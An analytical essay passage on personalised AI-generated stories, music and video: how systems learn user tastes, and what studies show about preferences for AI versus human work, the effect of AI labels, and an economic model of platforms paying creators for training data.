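Joan finishes the bus story and immediately asks for another. The last step takes in this reaction and changes either her profile or the generator. *TailorMind* (2026) does the first, using feedback to improve the profile from which it generates text and images. Kuaishou does the second as well, training its models on what people do after seeing an advert. Leaving out some technical detail, its reward for a video is

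R = F − λ_a·max(0, τ_a − A) − λ_q·max(0, τ_q − Q)

F combines clicks, likes, saves and purchases with predictions of them, because real reactions are rare and slow to arrive. A measures how well the video matches the user's predicted interests, and Q measures its quality. The system subtracts a penalty only when A or Q falls below its minimum, τ. Above those minimums, a closer match or higher quality raises the video's score only if it also raises F.

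About half of Kuaishou's 1.87% rise in advertising revenue came without generating any new videos. An improved way of describing users' interests, used to pick from existing adverts, accounted for 0.90 percentage points. Generation and its reward training added the rest, a little under one point, which can still be a lot of money for a company of Kuaishou's size.

### Where the process breaks

New users are a problem because the system has little data on them. The REBECA study left out anyone who had liked fewer than 100 photographs, so its results apply only to people with a long history of likes. *TailorMind* describes short, messy histories as hard to turn into reliable instructions for a generator. Four ratings were enough for PREFINE, but each came with a comment explaining it.

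Even with comments, four ratings can be interpreted in many ways. Suppose Joan loved the ghost story partly because it was set in the town where she grew up. She didn't mention this, so her profile lists the unexplained ghost as the only reason she liked it. The next ten stories have unexplained ghosts too, and she slowly loses interest.

Joan may not know why she liked it. People often recognise what they enjoy without being able to describe it, so asking them for better prompts won't help. REBECA avoids this problem by learning from users' past ratings instead of their words, but it can't easily discover from those ratings that they would like something they have never seen. A system could vary one feature at a time and record how the user responds, although that means showing them some works they won't like. If it keeps reinforcing the tastes it has already found, it may gradually narrow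 what they see.

The most serious problem is that what holds people's attention can differ from what they would choose on reflection. Suppose the system gives Joan a serial in which every chapter ends on a cliffhanger. She reads until two in the morning and wishes she hadn't. By clicks and reading time the serial is a success, so a system trained on those signals will write her more like it. Kuaishou's reward has minimum standards for quality and relevance, but it doesn't measure whether people were glad afterwards that they watched.

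Television producers and novelists also use cliffhangers, but they write them for a large audience. A personalised system can learn which ones keep Joan awake. The system could ask her the next day whether the evening was well spent, and give that answer more weight than her reading time. This change would be fairly easy, but a company that earns money from every extra hour has little reason to make it.

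### How long and how expensive

The bus story is short enough for a model to work with all of it at once. In longer works, mistakes have more time to build up. Google explains on its Co-Director page that small errors in a video's script can lead to broken logic or "identity drift", in which a character gradually turns into someone else. Do, Song and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by making a video one segment at a time. Before each segment, their system looks up what has happened so far and how things looked. It then generates the segment, corrects it and adds the result to its memory.

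Such methods have not yet made long films routine. In *Google tests AI agents on short film-making project* (July 2026), Tarre described an experiment in which ten crews of three AI agents each produced more than 25 films in total. Together the films lasted about 44 minutes, an average of under two minutes each.

Limits on video length rose quickly in the autumn. A single clip now usually lasts 15 to 30 seconds, up from roughly 8 to 20 seconds in the middle of the year, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Sand.ai's MAGI-2 generates 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in one go and took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to 罗's November report, *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (2026). In October, the video service Higgsfield raised its limit from about one minute to more than ten, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to keep characters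 and scenes consistent, according to gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026). That is long enough for a short film or a cartoon episode, although the story may not stay coherent throughout.

Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 per second of video at a modest resolution, or $4.20 a minute, as gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026) reported in November. invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026) found that prices varied roughly 17-fold between models, and listed Google's Veo 3.1 at $0.40 per second, or $24 a minute. Images and songs cost far less than video, and companies often sell them through monthly subscriptions, so the price of each one depends on how many the subscriber makes.

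At Google's lower price, 90 minutes of video would cost $378 if every clip were right the first time. Someone who kept one clip in five would pay $1,890. That is a tiny fraction of a studio film's budget, but Joan would have to pay all of it herself.

She might also have to wait. Kuaishou's system takes about three minutes to make an advert. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *AI Music for the AI Age* (2026) describes a five-minute music video that took 12 hours of processing, although a single prompt produced the lyrics, music and pictures. PYMNTS reports that the start-up Kaon AI has raised $60 million to remove the wait by generating a different story world for each viewer in real time. Every new work would still need computing power and some way to catch harmful or broken results before the viewer sees them, whereas a catalogue service can check a film once for all its viewers.

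## What people like, and whether it matters to them who made it

A generated story is worth Joan's money and the wait only if she enjoys it, and she will usually know that no person wrote it. Researchers have mostly studied whether people enjoy generated work separately from how knowing its origin affects them. Some ask people which of two works they prefer without saying where the works came from. Others show everyone the same work but vary what they say about its maker. Hardly any of the works are personalised, so the results are better evidence about generated art in general than about the value of tailoring it to one person.

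### Works judged without labels

For *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller took ten stories of about 500 words that had won places in a flash-fiction competition. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reduce each story to a one-sentence premise and then write a new story from the premise alone. In one of the competition stories, a man drinks on a park bench and remembers screaming his missing child's name in a playground. In GPT-4o's version, a grieving father clutches a stuffed lion and resolves to change. The researchers showed the pairs to 101 readers without saying where the stories came from. Readers enjoyed the model's story more in 67% of the 505 votes.

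The researchers also asked which story in each pair was kitschier. In a pilot, the votes had split almost evenly because people meant different things by the word, so in the main study each reader first chose one of four definitions.

| What the reader meant by "kitsch" | Votes calling the model's story kitschier | Chance of enjoying the model's story more after calling it kitschier |
|---|---|---|
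| Emotionally charged | 85.1% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and take in | 70.6% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 31.8% | 28.6% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 42.2% | 71.9% |

Klinge and colleagues define kitsch as work that combines stock emotions with an easy, conventional style. Readers who defined it by either of those features usually found the model's stories kitschier, and they usually enjoyed them more. The figure for readers who defined kitsch as "bad art" is low mostly because they would seldom apply the word to a story they preferred, and most readers preferred the model's.

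The researchers blame the way companies train these models. Companies first train a model to predict likely next words, which favours conventional phrasing, and then tune it towards answers that human raters like. If the researchers are right, a system that writes for one reader is built on a model trained to produce what most readers like. Joan, who dislikes tearful speeches, would have to work against that training. But ten pairs of very short stories from one model are a narrow basis for a general claim about generated art.

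Readers with literary training can react very differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by further training a separate copy on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then chose between unlabelled human and AI passages, with no writer judging their own work.

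| Share choosing the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than percentages do. If 70% of general readers choose the AI passage, the odds of choosing it are 70/30 and the odds of choosing the human one are 30/70, so the odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 5.4. The same conversion gives the table's figures for the prompted models.

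Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that had put the trained writers off. But the human competitors were students imitating authors such as Margaret Atwood, so the results don't show that the model writes better than the authors themselves. The passages were also too short to test whether a plot holds together. A New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite found a narrower margin among more than 86,000 readers, 54% of whom preferred the AI text.

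The disagreement among general readers may matter more for personalised art than the averages do. In judging which passage in the fine-tuned comparison was better written, the trained writers scored 0.67 for agreement and general readers scored 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. General readers' tastes may really differ, in which case a system that learned each reader's taste could please them more than one that wrote for the average. Or many of them may have had no firm preference and picked almost at random. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish these explanations, since real tastes should produce mostly the same choices.

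The best evidence on music is about whether people can tell AI-made songs from human ones. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent musicians, and analysed the answers of 308 listeners. When the pairing was random, listeners who named one song as AI-made were right 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time, presumably because there were fewer other differences to distract them. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better. The Suno songs date from February 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to spot.

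Figueiredo and colleagues tested whether people could identify AI-generated songs but didn't ask which songs they preferred. They cite an earlier study by Grötschla and colleagues, in which participants generally preferred AI songs to similar ones by independent artists. Neither study included famous musicians, whose songs also appeal to people because others know them.

Results for pictures are mixed. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues) found that people preferred human art when they compared pictures directly, but the result conflicted with this when they rated pictures one at a time. In late 2024, Scott Alexander ran a much larger test, posting 50 pictures on his blog, 26 of them AI-generated, and asking readers which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of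 11,123 people and found that AI pictures made up 55.6% of their favourites, slightly more than the 52% of pictures that were AI-generated. But Alexander had left out AI images with obvious faults, so the result describes good generated pictures rather than typical ones.

People also tended to believe that a human had made their favourite picture. They attributed it to a human 76.6% of the time, while other people did so for the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones. Either people take their own enjoyment as a sign of a human artist, or believing in a human artist makes them enjoy a picture more. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Again, people more often guessed that a human had written the poems they rated higher. The order of the questions therefore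 can't explain the whole link, but a reader may suspect from the first line that an AI wrote the poem and rate it accordingly.

### What an AI label changes

Joan can't make this mistake about a story she has just asked a machine to write. Experiments in which people know about the AI are therefore more realistic for personalised art.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of these, 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated a piece of creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it, by an average of 6.2% according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and stories about aliens and robots, as PsyPost's *People consistently devalue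 creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes, but nothing reliably removed the effect. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) pooled the results of earlier experiments. Labelling a work as AI-made slightly reduced how much people liked it and how beautiful they found it, and moderately reduced how much meaning and skill they saw in it. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the effect was weaker among younger people and in studies that weren't conducted online. De Rooij objects that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, when artists mostly use it as a tool. That criticism applies less to personalised art, because a system such as REBECA, which generates pictures without a prompt, is fairly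 close to the independent artist those experiments described.

Swapping the labels on human and AI work gives a cleaner test of their effect. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw true ones and some saw false ones. Readers favoured passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. AI models doing the same task favoured them by 34.3 points, which is another reason not to use a model's judgments in place of readers'.

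Two other experiments found weaker effects. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-generated instrumental music to 178 people. They told one group that AI had composed it, told another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess whether each piece was by a human or an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 2.88 in the AI group, 3.18 in the soundtrack group and 2.87 in the guessing group. Suspecting that AI made the music may therefore reduce liking as much as being told so. Alternatively, people may like music more when they imagine it in a film.

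When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the participants, including their attitudes to AI, the soundtrack group's advantage fell to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. Labels may still make a difference, since the plausible values ran from just below zero to 0.43. But the choice of generator clearly mattered more, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points higher than those from a rival program, Stable Audio. If these results carry over to newer tools, a modest improvement in quality could outweigh the effect of the label.

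In *Know Your Author* (2026), researchers gave American readers short stories written by an AI and varied who was named as the author. The label had no reliable effect on how readers evaluated the stories, although those told that an AI was the author assumed the story had taken far less time to write. Soon afterwards, 14% of readers couldn't recall who had been named as the author. The two stories were short and uplifting, and readers might care more about who wrote a painful memoir.

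An average penalty may also overstate the problem for personalised art, because people choose whether to use a generator. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, people with a better opinion of AI liked the music more, whatever the researchers had told them about it. The people who dislike AI most will rarely ask it for a song, so the typical user probably minds AI-made work less than the typical participant in these studies. Platforms such as Instagram that put generated works into everybody's feed would not have this self-selected audience.

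### Whether people who dislike AI art act on it

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, but saying so didn't commit them to paying. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested what people do when they have to give something up.

Researchers gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew an AI had. Halfway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

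The researchers' method gives people a reason to answer honestly. Each person states the most they would pay, and the researchers draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than that maximum, the person pays the drawn price and reads the ending. Otherwise they keep the money and don't read it. People who overstate their maximum risk paying more than the ending is worth to them, and people who understate it risk missing an ending they would have been happy to buy at the drawn price.

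Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who didn't, with the largest drops for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they offered almost the same amount of money for the ending, about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents between the groups. They also offered about as much work for it and spent only about 2% less time reading. After the test, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among these participants, those who had seen the label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who hadn't, but still offered about as much for the ending.

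The experiment can't show that people's objections to AI writing are empty. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to payment at the same rate, it would reduce the average offer by about 1.3 cents. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. It is strong evidence against a large premium, such as people paying 50% more for human work.

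The payment also did nothing for the author, because the researchers deducted it from the bonus. Among those who said they valued human writing more, 63.9% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, but they had no way to support a writer by paying. People who are halfway through a story also want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. Some of them might never have started a story labeled as AI-written if they had been choosing a book in a shop. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this last limit.

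In Alexander's test, which used unlabelled pictures, 47% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art picked an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-made, even the harshest critics chose them almost as often as they would have by picking at random. Of the critics who chose an AI picture, 80% believed that a human had made it. Failing to recognise AI art doesn't make their objection to it hypocritical.

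Dislike of AI may have more effect on what people do in front of others. In *Know Your Author*, readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend stories with an AI label. Abel and Johnson's participants made their offers privately, and the researchers note that people might pay extra for human work when others can see them. People would mostly enjoy personalised works in private, so embarrassment would do little to stop them. It could still stop them from sharing the works, which would make it harder for a good generated song to reach other people.

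### Works made for the user, and works the user helped to make

None of these experiments tested whether people prefer a work that suits their own taste. Suppose Joan reads three generated stories without knowing which is which. The system wrote one from her profile, one from another reader's profile and one without any profile. If she gives them scores of P (personal), O (other) and G (generic), then

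P − G = (P − O) + (O − G)

Suppose Joan rates a story written for her (P), a story written for someone else (O) and a generic story (G). P − O is the benefit of matching the story to Joan. O − G is the benefit of writing for any particular person, which might make a story more specific and so more interesting to everybody. In the PREFINE study, a personal rubric added about 1.1 points to students' ratings, but that figure is P − G. If the students would also have rated each other's synopses 0.6 points above the generic ones, only 0.5 points would have come from matching.

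No known trial has given people all three kinds of artwork. The closest published comparison is *PAIGE* (2024), in which researchers generated educational podcasts and adapted some of them to individual students. Students didn't find the personalised versions more attractive than the general ones. Some wanted more references to their interests and others wanted fewer. This suggests that adding things a person likes doesn't guarantee they will like the result, though the finding may not apply to songs or stories, because a lesson on a set subject leaves little room for taste.

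People may also value a work because they helped to make it. Psychologists have found that people put a disproportionately high value on things they have partly created, and call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble themselves. *Assisted music creation with Flow Machines* (2020), a paper on composing with AI, suggests that the effect disappears if the algorithm does all the creative work. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

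The most relevant evidence comes from Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*. In two of their three studies, 451 people who regularly use AI each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. The second of these studies had 250 British participants, who gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Made alone | Made with AI |
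|---|---|---|
| Contains the maker's love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Took effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Positive feelings while making it | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |

People thought their AI-assisted works were nearly as good as those they made without AI, but the difference in how attached they felt was much larger. This is evidence against the idea that a generated song will mean as much to its maker as one they wrote themselves. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) likewise found that personalised AI suggestions weakened people's sense of ownership over their writing, although it studied essays rather than art.

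Relying on memory may skew this comparison, because people asked for something they made alone may think of the project they are proudest of, and they may turn to AI for work they care less about. Carson and colleagues found that the two sets contained similar kinds of work, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out. Most people who generate a song would never have written one, so the most important question here is whether they prefer their own generated song to a stranger's, which the comparison doesn't test.

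A score of 3.92 for love is close to the middle of the scale, so many people evidently feel some attachment to what they make with AI. Mikey Shulman's fondness for the songs he made with his five-year-old is believable, but it might come more from the time they spent together than from the songs. To test whether people enjoy making a work or just having one that fits their taste, researchers could generate works from every participant's profile and let only half of the participants write prompts as well. If the other half preferred the works generated for them, the preference would have to come from the fit, because they had no part in the making.

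### Liking a work once, and coming back to it

Nearly all of these experiments measured a first reaction, often to something that took a few minutes to read or hear. A first reaction doesn't measure lasting interest, which matters because people replay a favourite song for years and reread novels, and a subscription service needs its users to return.

A first reaction to AI-generated work can be misleading when the technology itself is interesting. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024), Swiss participants read news articles and were then told whether AI had been involved. Those told that it had were more willing to continue reading, by a little over half a standard deviation, but they weren't more willing to read such articles in future. The researchers attributed the increase to curiosity. People may be curious about their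 first personalised song for the same reason, so a single session can't show whether they would keep wanting more.

The longest known trial of personalised works lasted seven days. In *NoRe*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) built a system that turned diary entries into songs. GPT-4o wrote a description of the music from each entry, and Suno generated the song. Over the week, fifteen people produced 50 entries with songs, or about one every two days each. In interviews, they said the music helped them relive and reflect on what had happened. In an earlier study, 15 regular diary writers preferred songs when the model interpreted the diary freely than when it followed fixed rules linking emotions to tempo and harmony. This is encouraging for systems that need little input from the user.

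But the trial had no comparison group. The participants might have enjoyed a well-chosen existing song, or a song generated from somebody else's diary, just as much. A week is also too short for the novelty to wear off, and people who keep diaries are unusually interested in reflecting on their own lives. Park and colleagues showed that such songs can please people for a few days, but not that people would choose them over their usual music.

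Klinge and colleagues suspect that easily enjoyable stories give readers less to discover on rereading. If so, people would prefer generated works in single comparisons but not over a year. However, people tend to like familiar things more, so a personalised song could grow on its listener through repetition, as pop songs do. A trial could test these predictions by randomly giving people personalised songs, generic generated songs or human songs that a recommender system chose for them, then counting which ones they still played unprompted after several months.

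## When a consumer generates a work instead of buying one

Joan could also buy a published story. It may not quite suit her, but it would save her some effort in prompting an AI. Luo and colleagues model this choice for a platform that offers both options, much as the picture library Shutterstock does. Its customers can buy a contributor's photograph or prompt an AI trained on contributors' photographs.

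The model spreads consumers evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to their taste. Creator L, whose work has the lower quality, is at 0, and creator H, whose work has the higher quality, is at 1. Suppose L writes ghost stories and H writes comedies. Joan likes both ghosts and parish councils, so put her at 0.4. The taste mismatch is the distance between a reader and a creator. For a reader at point x, the options are worth:

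Buying from L: q_L − P − x

Buying from H: q_H − P − (1 − x)

Generating: q_AI − P_AI − κ

Here q is quality, P is the price of either creator's work, P_AI is the price of a generated work and κ is prompting effort. All four are in the same units, as if readers could put a price on quality and effort. The last line has no mismatch term because the model assumes that a reader who puts in the effort gets a story that suits her exactly. Each reader chooses the option worth most to her, or nothing if all three are worth less than zero.

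### With the prices held fixed

Suppose L's quality is 0.6, H's is 0.8, and each charges 0.2. Buying from L is then worth 0.4 − x to a reader at x, and buying from H is worth x − 0.4. Without an AI, L serves the 40% of readers below 0.4 and H serves the 60% above it. Joan, at 0.4, is on the border and gains nothing from either purchase. L's ghost story has a quality of 0.6, but subtracting 0.4 for the mismatch with her taste and 0.2 for the price leaves zero.

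Now a generator enters the market with quality 0.7 and price 0.4. If prompting takes no effort, a generated story is worth 0.3 to every reader after subtracting the price. Ghost stories beat that only for readers below 0.1, and comedies only for readers above 0.7. The 60% of readers in between choose the generator.

| Prompting effort | L's share | Generator's share | H's share |
|---|---|---|---|
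| No generator | 40% | – | 60% |
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The readers whose tastes are worst served by human stories switch first. Joan gains 0.3 by switching, while a reader at 0, who already gets 0.4 from a ghost story, stays with L. The generated story costs twice as much as a human one and is worse than H's, so readers switch only because it fits their tastes better. If generating a story takes no effort, each creator loses 30 readers in every 100, which is three-quarters of L's readers but only half of H's.

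Fewer consumers switch to the generator as the effort of using it, κ, increases. The generator's share is 2 × (0.3 − κ), so each extra 0.1 of effort lowers it by 20 percentage points. When κ reaches 0.3, the share is zero and even Joan has no reason to switch.

Prompting can be hard even when the model is able to make the picture a person wants. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed people a picture that an image model had made and gave them five attempts to get the same model to reproduce it. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model that rewrote the first prompt without seeing the target achieved about half as much improvement as people did, so much of their improvement may have been luck.

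In a second test, people chose between suggested variations of a picture instead of writing, and their improvement more than doubled. The image models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be easier to direct. These results don't give a value for κ, but they suggest that effort depends heavily on how a program lets people say what they want.

### When the platform sets the prices

In the full model, the platform sets both prices. Creators receive a share of sales of their own work and pay a participation cost to stay on the platform. If a creator leaves, the platform can no longer train its AI on her work. Luo and colleagues compare a platform that trains on creators' work without paying them for it with one that shares the generator's revenue equally among creators who agree to the training.

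The table below applies the paper's formulas to the same two creators, assuming that prompting takes no effort and that the AI's quality comes entirely from the creators' work, so its quality is again 0.7. Creators get 30% of revenue, as in the paper's illustrations, and participation costs are half the highest level at which both would have stayed before the AI arrived. Amounts of money are per 100 readers, and the parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

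| | Before the AI | AI, creators unpaid for data | AI, creators paid for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Price of generated work | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| L's readers | 25 | 8.5 | 0 |
| H's readers | 45 | 28.5 | 5 |
| Generator's readers | – | 63 | 95 |
| L's income after costs | 1.3 | 0 | 8.7 |
| H's income after costs | 3.0 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| Platform's profit | 17.2 | 57.4 | 49.2 |
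| Consumer surplus | 13.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Total surplus | 34.7 | 64.5 | 67.3 |

Consumer surplus is what the works are worth to readers minus what they pay, and total surplus is the sum of the gains to readers, creators and the platform.

Before the AI, the platform charges 0.35 rather than 0.20. It loses the 30 readers in the middle of the line, including Joan, but 70 readers at 0.35 bring in more money than 100 at 0.20.

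Once the platform has a generator, it wants readers to use it. If it doesn't pay for data, it keeps the full 0.70 from a generated story, but only about 0.36 from a human one after paying the creator her share. It could move more readers to the generator by raising the price of human stories. But L's only income is from her sales, and at any price above 0.52 her sales no longer cover her costs, so she leaves the platform and removes her stories.

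If L left, the platform would earn less than it did before it had an AI. The AI's quality would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and it would have only comedies to draw on. Readers would need to do more prompting the further their tastes were from comedy. In the model, this extra effort exactly equals a reader's mismatch with H. The AI and H would therefore appeal to the same readers in the same order, and whichever offered the better combination of quality and price would take all of them. The platform couldn't profit from both. It therefore holds the price at 0.52, so that L sells just enough to stay.

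Paying creators for their data, at 15% of the generator's revenue each, removes this restraint. Even with 63 readers using the generator, L would receive 6.6, about five times her participation cost, so the platform can keep her data without keeping her readers. The platform raises the price of human stories to 0.75, which is more than a ghost story is worth to anyone, so L sells nothing. H keeps the 5 readers closest to her, who will pay more for a comedy than for a generated story.

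Creators lose readers because the price of their own work has gone up, not because the AI has become better or cheaper. If Luo and colleagues are right, a platform that starts paying for training data should raise the price of human works without changing the price of generated ones. Researchers could test this prediction.

Both creators nevertheless earn far more, because they share in 95 sales at 0.70. Total surplus rises because most readers who switch get a story that suits them better. A reader at 0.05 valued a ghost story at 0.55 and values a generated story at 0.70. Some of H's keenest readers lose a little, since a comedy was worth more than 0.70 to them, but the other readers' gains are larger.

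Readers keep none of this gain. The platform charges 0.70 for a story worth 0.70 to them, so those who switch end up with no surplus. That includes Joan, even though she finally has a ghost comedy. The few who stay with H pay more.

The platform's profit also falls, from 57.4 to 49.2, so in this example it would pay for data only if the law required it. If participation costs were higher, the platform would have to charge less for human stories to keep L, and eventually it would be cheaper to pay her for her data. Here that happens when the participation cost reaches about four-fifths of the highest value the model allows.

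The AI's arrival had already cut consumer surplus from 13.3 to 4.4 before anyone paid for data. The generator made nobody worse off when prices were fixed, but now one company sets the price of both options and can raise the price of human stories. Luo and colleagues assume that the reader's fallback is a general-purpose AI elsewhere, and set its value at zero. If such an AI could write Joan a story that left her 0.2 better off, the platform would have to cut its price to 0.50 to keep her. Competition between AI companies would therefore undo the loss to consumers more easily than any other result.

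The creators' gains are also measured only in money. A writer who would rather have 25 readers than a larger cheque from a data fund is worse off in the last column. The quality of the creators' work is also fixed, so the model doesn't show whether L would keep writing good ghost stories once nobody read them.

Better AI widens the difference between the two policies. Suppose the AI's quality rises by 0.1, to match H's. Without payment for data, the platform charges more for generated stories and leaves the creators' price and sales unchanged. With payment, it moves every reader to the generator, and both creators earn only data payments.

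An AI that equals or beats human creators is a realistic case. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports experiments with 1,025 participants in which people designed computer games with an AI coding agent and sold them. Games that an AI designed by itself did better than games by either amateurs or professional creatives. Telling buyers that a human had designed a game didn't make them willing to pay more for it, which supports leaving a premium for human work out of the model. The AI's games did better even without the advantage in fit that the model gives AI, since they weren't tailored to individual players.

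### How much depends on the assumptions

The generator's readers are those whose tastes fall between the two creators, so adding creators would leave it with fewer readers. If prices are fixed again and a third writer enters at 0.5, with quality 0.7 and the same price of 0.2, the generator's share falls from 60% to 20% when prompting takes no effort. Real catalogues have thousands of creators, but real tastes also differ in many ways, not just one. A reader might find funny ghost stories but none set on a night bus.

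More creators would also weaken the result on compensation. The platform protects L's sales because losing her would ruin its AI, but few writers among thousands would matter that much. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when creators' works overlap, each one who sells her work for training also sells part of what the others offer, which lowers the price of everyone's work. In the paper's model, the market under-rewards the most original creators the most, because the AI company prefers representative data. If the platform can easily replace any one creator, it has little reason to hold prices down to keep her in business. She loses her readers whether or not it pays for data, so payment adds less to displacement.

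Creators can also start using AI themselves. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models many creators competing for attention, and those with the highest costs of making work by hand switch to AI first. In the simulations, a stronger AI reduced human creators' total earnings but could raise the average among the few who remained. L's counterpart in this model stops making her own work, whereas in Luo and colleagues' model she stays on as a supplier of data.

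Each reader in Luo and colleagues' study takes only one story, so anyone who generates a story can't also buy one. Some generated stories don't replace a sale, because 30 of every 100 readers bought nothing before the generator was available. Without payment for data, creators lose 33 sales per 100 readers while the generator makes 63 stories, so about 52% of generated stories replace a human one. With payment, the figure is 68%. Both percentages would fall if readers could generate one story and buy another, and had time to read both.

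Subscriptions, by contrast, make readers more likely to choose the generator. Suppose Joan has already paid monthly fees for a generator and for a library of human stories. The generator's higher price no longer counts against it when she picks tonight's story. At a prompting effort of 0.3, no reader chose the generator when stories were sold singly, but with subscriptions it gets 40% of the choices.

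Luo and colleagues also leave out the pleasure of reading a work that other people know. If this pleasure added 0.1 to the value of both creators' stories, the generator's share would fall from 60% to 40% at the fixed prices. With payment for data and prices set by the platform, H would keep 10 readers instead of 5, but L would still have none.

The assumption about taste is harder to accept. It supposes that everyone on the line knows her own taste, and that an AI that has learned from both creators can serve the middle of the line as easily as the ends. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), people must decide how much to tell an AI about what they want. Those with common tastes accept its standard output, which is nearly right for them. Those with more unusual tastes explain more. Those with the most unusual tastes don't use AI, because explaining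 would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Most listeners can't write their own songs, so for them doing without AI would mean going back to the catalogue.

The worst-served consumers might not switch first if prompting takes more effort for people with unusual tastes. For example, prompting effort might equal the distance to the nearest creator, because the AI also works best with familiar kinds of story. At the fixed prices, a generated story would then be worth 0.3 minus that distance, while a ghost story is worth 0.4 minus the distance to L and a comedy 0.6 minus the distance to H. The nearest creator's story would always be worth more, so the generator would sell nothing. Personalised art can help people with unusual tastes only if their prompting effort rises more slowly than the mismatch between their tastes and existing work.

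Finding out what one likes also takes time, which the people in Vafa and colleagues' test didn't need to spend because they could see the target. Joan may not know that she wants a ghost comedy until she has read one. If she has to discover this by writing prompts, creators keep more of their readers. But searching a catalogue takes time too, and a system that learns her taste from past ratings, as REBECA does with pictures, could spare her both the search and the prompt, which would favour generating a work over buying one.

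Effort protects creators much less when the platform can change its prices. With fixed prices and an effort of 0.2, the generator got only 20% of readers. A platform that pays for data would cut the generator's price from 0.70 to 0.50, and the generator would keep 85% of readers. L would start selling again only once effort passed about 0.24, and at 0.3 she would have 5% of readers.

The result on compensation depends on the AI needing the creators' data and losing it when they leave. If the platform could keep using old stories forever, it would no longer have to keep L or H in business. Without paying for data, it would keep 0.70 from each generated story but at most 0.56 from a comedy, even at the highest price any reader would pay, so it would move every reader to the generator. If a law made it hand over 30% of the generator's revenue, it would keep only 0.49 from each generated story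 and would earn more by selling comedies at 0.75 to H's 5 keenest readers. Payment for data would then slightly reduce displacement instead of increasing it.

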